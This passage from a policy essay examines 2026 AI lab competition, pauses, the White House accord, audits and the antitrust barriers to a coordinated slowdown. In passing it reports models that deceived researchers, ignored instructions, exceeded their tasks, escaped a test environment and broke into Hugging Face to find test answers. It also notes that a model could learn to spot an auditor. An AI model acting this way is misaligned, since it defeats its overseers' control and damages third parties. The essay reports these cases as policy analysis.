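Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict the model. Computing power was scarce, a model that big is expensive to run, and the news that it was too dangerous to sell was valuable publicity. Critics had accused the company before of using safety warnings to its own advantage. When it reported an AI-run cyberattack in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. AT&T's history is a reason to take that suspicion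 seriously, although AT&T restricted its rivals' equipment rather than its own product, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic could hold back its model without losing the market to a rival because no competitor was selling an equally capable one. A week later, OpenAI also limited a model for cybersecurity work to vetted users. Anthropic's decision shows that a company can exercise restraint when it is ahead, but not what Anthropic would have done if a rival had been about to sell the same abilities to everyone.

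### OpenAI stops, and stops again

OpenAI faced a harder test that summer. It had recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when it concluded on August 7 that a model in development called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

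Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough and it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI therefore stopped while its closest competitor kept going. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

The new precautions were expensive. OpenAI began running detectors on its models' internal activity, with more powerful AI investigators to follow up anything suspicious. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 percent to the inference computing being monitored, which is the computing a model uses to produce its output. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on inference would need another $200 million to monitor it. If a serious alarm can't be ruled out within 30 minutes, staff are supposed to pause the work.

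It is less clear how far OpenAI kept its promise. The framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra *might* be at that level and stopped only part of the work, letting some training and evaluation continue under the strictest new controls. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, so the interruption lasted weeks. OpenAI says that by then it had added an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and that a model must pass it before employees may use it.

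*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the pause. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The second stop came on September 28, six days after OpenAI and Anthropic had undercut each other's prices. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting that, in tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Such faults do the most damage when a model works without human help,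 and the ability to do more of that work was going to be Astra's main selling point.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. The cancelled launch had been planned for October, so customers waited between two and six weeks longer for a better model. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra business the improved model would have brought. It has not published an estimate of that loss.

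While OpenAI held back a flawed model, its rivals took the lead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, took first place in the rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis on October 28. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI scored it 174 on an index that combines many tests, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point lead equaled about four months of normal progress. But Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week later, was roughly level with Fable. Holding back the flawed model seems to have put OpenAI behind for a short time and done no lasting damage that these tests can detect.

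The same company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024 to meet a launch date. Competition was at least as strong in 2026, so rivalry alone can't explain how a lab treats its tests. The danger had grown by then, and so had the legal risk, with nine states about to sue and investors reading the prospectus. Choi and colleagues' model similarly predicts that firms race when the danger is moderate and wait when it is large.

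### Does competition make models behave?

Will Rinehart writes on technology policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), he argues that the race has helped, because the pressure to release new models has given labs a powerful reason to build better tools for finding and fixing bad behaviour.

His main example is Petri, an AI auditor from Anthropic that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios meant to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse. A separate model then scores the conversation. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI after the GPT-4o launch and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said that these scores finally give researchers a measure they can steadily improve on. Misaligned behaviour in these tests fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and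 Google, even as their models became more capable.

Rinehart borrows his theory from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that nobody knows in advance what will make people safer and that societies have to find out by trial and error. Each correction makes the next one easier. If labs stopped building stronger models because the next step might be dangerous, they would also give up the knowledge they need to manage that danger.

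The likely reason is that labs will make what sells, which Frazier argued but Rinehart doesn't develop. Customers want a model that does what they ask, and an agent that invents test results or deletes the wrong files is a bad product. Amodei similarly told Fortune that businesses value trust and reliability.

But the trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Research methods improved over the same year, and there is no group of labs without competitors for comparison. Rinehart himself calls xAI, which sells in the same market, "a different story altogether". Labs also use the scores to guide their work, and a model could get a better score by learning to spot the auditor.

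More importantly, the argument covers only some kinds of harm. Suppose a lab has $50 million to spend on one of two fixes. The first stops its model from faking test results and would bring in $80 million of extra sales. The second makes the model less useful to hackers and would save third parties $200 million in expected damage, but no customer would pay more for it. Competition pushes the lab strongly towards the first fix, although the second is worth more to society.

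Misuse is the clearest case where customer demand doesn't make models safer. A customer who wants to break into a hospital's computers also wants a model that follows instructions, and a more obedient model helps him more unless the lab trains it to refuse. Honest customers may even dislike the safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate work. Flattery differs from misuse because it harms the user, who often enjoys it, as the protests over GPT-4o's removal showed.

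Rinehart's argument works best for misalignment that customers can see. The faults that led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra were of this kind, since few companies would want an agent that deceives them and opens applications without permission. The same faults also worry people who fear losing control of AI, so private and public interests largely coincide here. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a lab will delay a defective product in a price war. It is weaker evidence that a lab would delay a product that works perfectly for the buyer but endangers everyone else, and Mythos is a better example of that.

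The market rewards a model that seems honest, even if it has visible faults. Customers won't switch because of deception they never detect. Rinehart accepts that alignment may not keep pace with ability, and that a trend that held in 2025 could fail when models become ten times as capable.

### Grades for the labs

If competition pushed every lab towards safety, the labs under the most pressure should score well on safety. The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, allows a rough comparison. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Scores run from 0 to about 4, like an American grade point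 average.

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

The three frontier labs do better, averaging 2.35 compared with 1.08 for the other five. This fits the idea that firms trying to catch up take more risks, but the gap may have other causes. The frontier labs have more money for safety work and more lawyers telling them to document it, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety.

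Companies get higher grades for publishing information, so a careful but secretive lab would score badly. The institute also isn't neutral. Its president, Max Tegmark, has long campaigned for regulation, and he told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that they created the race by resisting binding rules. The grades also predate Anthropic's change of policy and everything OpenAI did in the summer and autumn of 2026.

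Still, the gap between companies is wide, which affects how many competitors are desirable. If new entrants resemble the lower half of the table, more of them will mean lower prices and more use of models from companies with weak safety practices. But no company, even at the top of the table, got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control, the area where customers have the least information.

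### The models that customers never see

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

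OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, much as it had written six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it may slow down or hold models back.

Doubts that employees share with reporters deserve more weight than an outsider's, because the employees have seen the test results and many would lose money if their employer stopped releasing models. However, these employees may not be typical of their colleagues, and a company preparing to sell shares can benefit from rumours that it has something extraordinary in the laboratory.

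In its reply, Anthropic identifies a weakness in judging labs by their releases. A lab can keep a dangerous model off the market and still use it to write code and do research, so its next model arrives sooner. OpenAI acknowledges that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could do damage during development, even without a malicious user. If a lab doesn't sell a model, buyers can't punish the lab for it, and a price war doesn't affect it.

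OpenAI proposed one way to deal with this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI. The rule would apply before there was a product to sell. It would also put any lab that followed it alone at a disadvantage, because a competitor's training runs are even harder to observe than its products.

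## The attempts of 2026 to slow down together

A lab that slows down by itself risks losing customers and researchers to one that doesn't. In the summer of 2026, people at the leading labs began to say so in public and asked for a way to slow down together.

### From a June essay to a September promise

Anthropic went first, publishing an essay on June 4 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

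In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for a pause. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that a pause by one lab would only change which company was in front.

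The next push followed an accident. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

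The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI research in case the world needed them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

By September some of them wanted more than the option to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A few days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly, without a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

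Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

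He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to fix, and he thought an extra year or two of work on these models could greatly reduce the danger.

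His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can examine how it trains models and not only the finished products. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working among their staff in the same way.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
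3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Neither company's chief executive promised to delay a product, and ten days later the two companies were undercutting each other's prices.

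### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

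1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that get into computer systems they weren't meant to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

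The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord, and it doesn't limit how fast a lab may develop or release models.

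Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The president had political reasons not to ask for more. Axios estimated in the summer that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

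The lack of penalties may matter less than who sees the audits. In the earlier two-lab example, each lab expects 50 if both test, 60 if it alone skips testing and 30 if both skip. A lab therefore does worse by cheating if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival finds out in time to skip too. Inspection can deter cheating without fines if rivals learn the result quickly. Under the accord, though, the auditor's findings go to the audited company's own board.

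Each company also hires its own auditor. Ross Anderson described how makers of security products shopped around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions, and a lab in a hurry is tempted to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a lab every day would be harder to mislead than visiting ones, but they need protection from being fired for reporting bad news.

### October to December

On October 4, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The FTC enforces antitrust law, so one of the officials supervising cooperation between the labs was also responsible for preventing collusion between them.

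In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still opposed a complete halt because he thought it was impractical, expected great benefits from AI and didn't want authoritarian states to build it first. In the same weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI each released their strongest public model so far.

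The task force met all six companies on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates they agreed on. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates. The labs had turned part of the accord into a timetable for audits but had not scheduled a slowdown.

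### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for the agreement. Price fixing is one, and another is an agreement to restrict output, because companies that all hold back supply can charge more.

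Suppose four labs agree to keep their next models off the market for six months. Like a cartel agreement, this would leave customers with the old models and spare the labs from cutting prices in response to a better product. If a court classified the pause as an output restriction, it wouldn't matter that the labs had acted only for safety.

The labs could argue for the rule of reason instead. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to an agreement among college sports teams, because a league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules. (The NCAA, which defended the agreement, still lost.) AI labs don't need an agreement to sell their products, so the comparison only partly helps them.

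Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, and the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers can't count on that.

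If the labs lost an antitrust suit over a pause, they would owe three times the plaintiffs' damages. Customers who proved that the pause had cost them $400 million would collect $1.2 billion. Customers and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause, so the FTC chairman's place on the task force offers the labs limited protection.

The risk to the labs depends on the scheme's design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers then stop work on similar models. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of this scheme.

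| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High, because it resembles an output restriction |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
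| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying it |

OpenAI's partial halt to training in August was voluntary. This kind of pause carries the least legal risk, but it leaves rivals free to continue. A more effective pause needs firm promises, notice to the other labs, inspection and a penalty for cheating. Each of these adds legal risk because it is evidence that the labs made an agreement. The two-lab example has the same problem, because inspection deters a lab from cheating only if its rival would find out, and sharing that information is also evidence of an agreement.

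Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk. Felstead expects courts to accept joint testing and sharing accident reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The accord's audits don't restrict what anyone can sell. Its regular meetings need more care, since discussing release dates or future prices could help the labs collude. The labs also couldn't agree to stop undercutting one another's prices, even to fund more safety research, because that would be price fixing.

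### Three ways to make it legal

Federal agencies could explain which collaborations between AI labs they would tolerate. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests new guidelines that would promise to judge safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Under the old guidelines, they presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the companies together had no more than 20 percent of the market, a limit that the leading AI labs would far exceed. Labs could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond, but neither approach would prevent a private lawsuit.

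Congress could go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to many joint research projects, and limits liability to actual damages for companies that notify the government. In the example above, they would owe $400 million instead of $1.2 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a fixed time and are open to review. Another possible model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI would protect a lab that warned its rivals about a dangerous ability, but might not protect an agreement to stop work because of it.

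The third option is for the government to order the slowdown. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so this avoids the antitrust problem. It also solves the problem of trust, provided someone enforces the law. Writing in June, Felstead considered it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

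The government had already stopped some releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders show that the government can act quickly. But it published few rules to go with them, and each order applied to one company, so a rival could gain. The orders also restricted access to finished models without limiting the training of new ones.

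### Would the leaders benefit?

A leading company has an obvious reason to like a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, or that Amodei should have so much say over the pace. Amodei's essay gives critics some support, since he writes that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a challenger hoping to catch up might want the leader to lose some of that advantage.

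Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. A $50 million model test would cost Anthropic less than 0.1 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would cost a company with $200 million in sales a quarter of its revenue. Developers of cheap open-weight models have particular reason to worry. According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weight models that appeared before the July statement. In its own response, the company said it had never advocated banning such models, but Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Ending that practice might make AI safer and would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

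AT&T cited safety to keep rivals off its network, which is a good reason to check safety claims, but Anthropic's case is stronger than AT&T's in two ways. Amodei described a specific danger, and the Hugging Face break-in was a documented, milder example of it. Anthropic also accepted outside evaluators before anyone required them. However, accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than a delay, and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models.

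Support from competitors is also evidence that the plan isn't simply a trick by one company. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement even though Meta was behind and a rule freezing everyone's position would have hurt it. Still, all the signatories worked for large, established companies. Future start-ups might lose the most from the plan, and they couldn't sign.

Suspecting the labs' motives doesn't settle whether the danger is real. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that honestly fears a catastrophe and one that only wants to make money can both gain from a rule that binds everyone. It is more useful to ask whether the proposed rule would treat newcomers and leaders alike, and whether someone other than the leaders would enforce it. Nolan's experts say the labs want neutral verification backed by the government, with the same rules for every company at the same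 time. The accord provides for outside auditors but not for a neutral enforcer.

### Concentrated power

Some people fear a small group controlling AI more than they fear a race. If the leading labs could jointly decide when to release new models, they would have much of the power of a monopoly without the merger review a monopoly would normally face. Cooperating on safety could also make it easier for them to cooperate on prices. Felstead, who shares some of this concern, wants a narrow exemption with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. He expects antitrust officials to keep watching the industry, in which a few suppliers control the chips.

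Handing the decision to the government moves the power but leaves it concentrated. A president who can hold back one lab's model and approve another's could reward friends and punish critics. Published thresholds, time limits and a right to appeal to a court would reduce that danger. Companies would also know in advance what they have to do, which they did not under the sudden restrictions of 2026.

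Competition for staff is a reason to keep several labs even if they all follow common rules. Amodei says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did so, he says, those companies became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the whole race by staying near the front to set an example.

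### Labs that didn't sign

None of the six signatories is Chinese, and an American law can't directly control how a lab in Beijing trains its models. If American labs slow down and foreign labs don't, the foreign labs will eventually catch up.

The size of the lead limits how much time a slowdown can gain. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and halve their pace. Their rivals gain half a month on them each month, so the lead lasts a year. In that year the American labs do six months' worth of work, which leaves six extra months for safety. Cutting the pace by only a quarter would make the lead last two years but would still gain six months. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require a longer lead or slower progress abroad.

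Followers might slow down too, to the extent that they copy the leaders. A lab that trains on the answers of American models learns less if those models improve more slowly. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would limit foreign labs' computing power, while the United States seeks an agreement with China on safety. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments would need some way to exchange information before they could verify an agreement to slow down, though the hotline is far from such an agreement.

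Foreign competition is a weaker objection to testing than to delay. A country can require safety tests for any AI service sold within its borders, just as it does for imported cars, so foreign and domestic companies face the same cost. This requirement doesn't work as well for an open-weight model that people can download from abroad, and it doesn't protect against an attacker in another country.

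### Mandatory testing with many competitors

In several of the racing models, more labs mean more danger. A government could respond by allowing mergers until only a few labs remain, or it could require every lab to meet the same safety standard and let any number of them compete. In the two-lab example, such a law would leave both labs better off, and they would still compete for the whole prize. The public would get safer AI models and keep price competition.

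Amodei's November proposal is largely of this kind. He wants a law that requires companies to assess risks, test their models, undergo audits and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Both points bear on the charge of self-interest, because a lab that only wanted protection would ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits.

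A testing law could avoid shutting out small companies if it applied only to models above a certain level of ability, or if the government paid for some of the tests. An independent body would have to write the standard, so that a new competitor didn't need its rivals' approval. The embedded evaluators would also see models that a lab uses internally and never sells, which ordinary product tests would miss.

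The larger problem is that nobody yet has a reliable test for the worst dangers, as Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds showed. Requiring a weak test might do harm if everyone treated a pass as proof of safety. Evaluators with daily access to training might notice problems that a standard test misses, but a law would need a rule for what happens when they disagree with the company.

Testing also doesn't necessarily slow the race, because labs can hurry through everything the law doesn't cover. Gan's estimates suggest that safety requirements are far more effective when combined with a common limit on speed. That limit is the part of Amodei's plan that most needs a law, since labs could hire evaluators without a law but might violate antitrust rules by agreeing on a pace.
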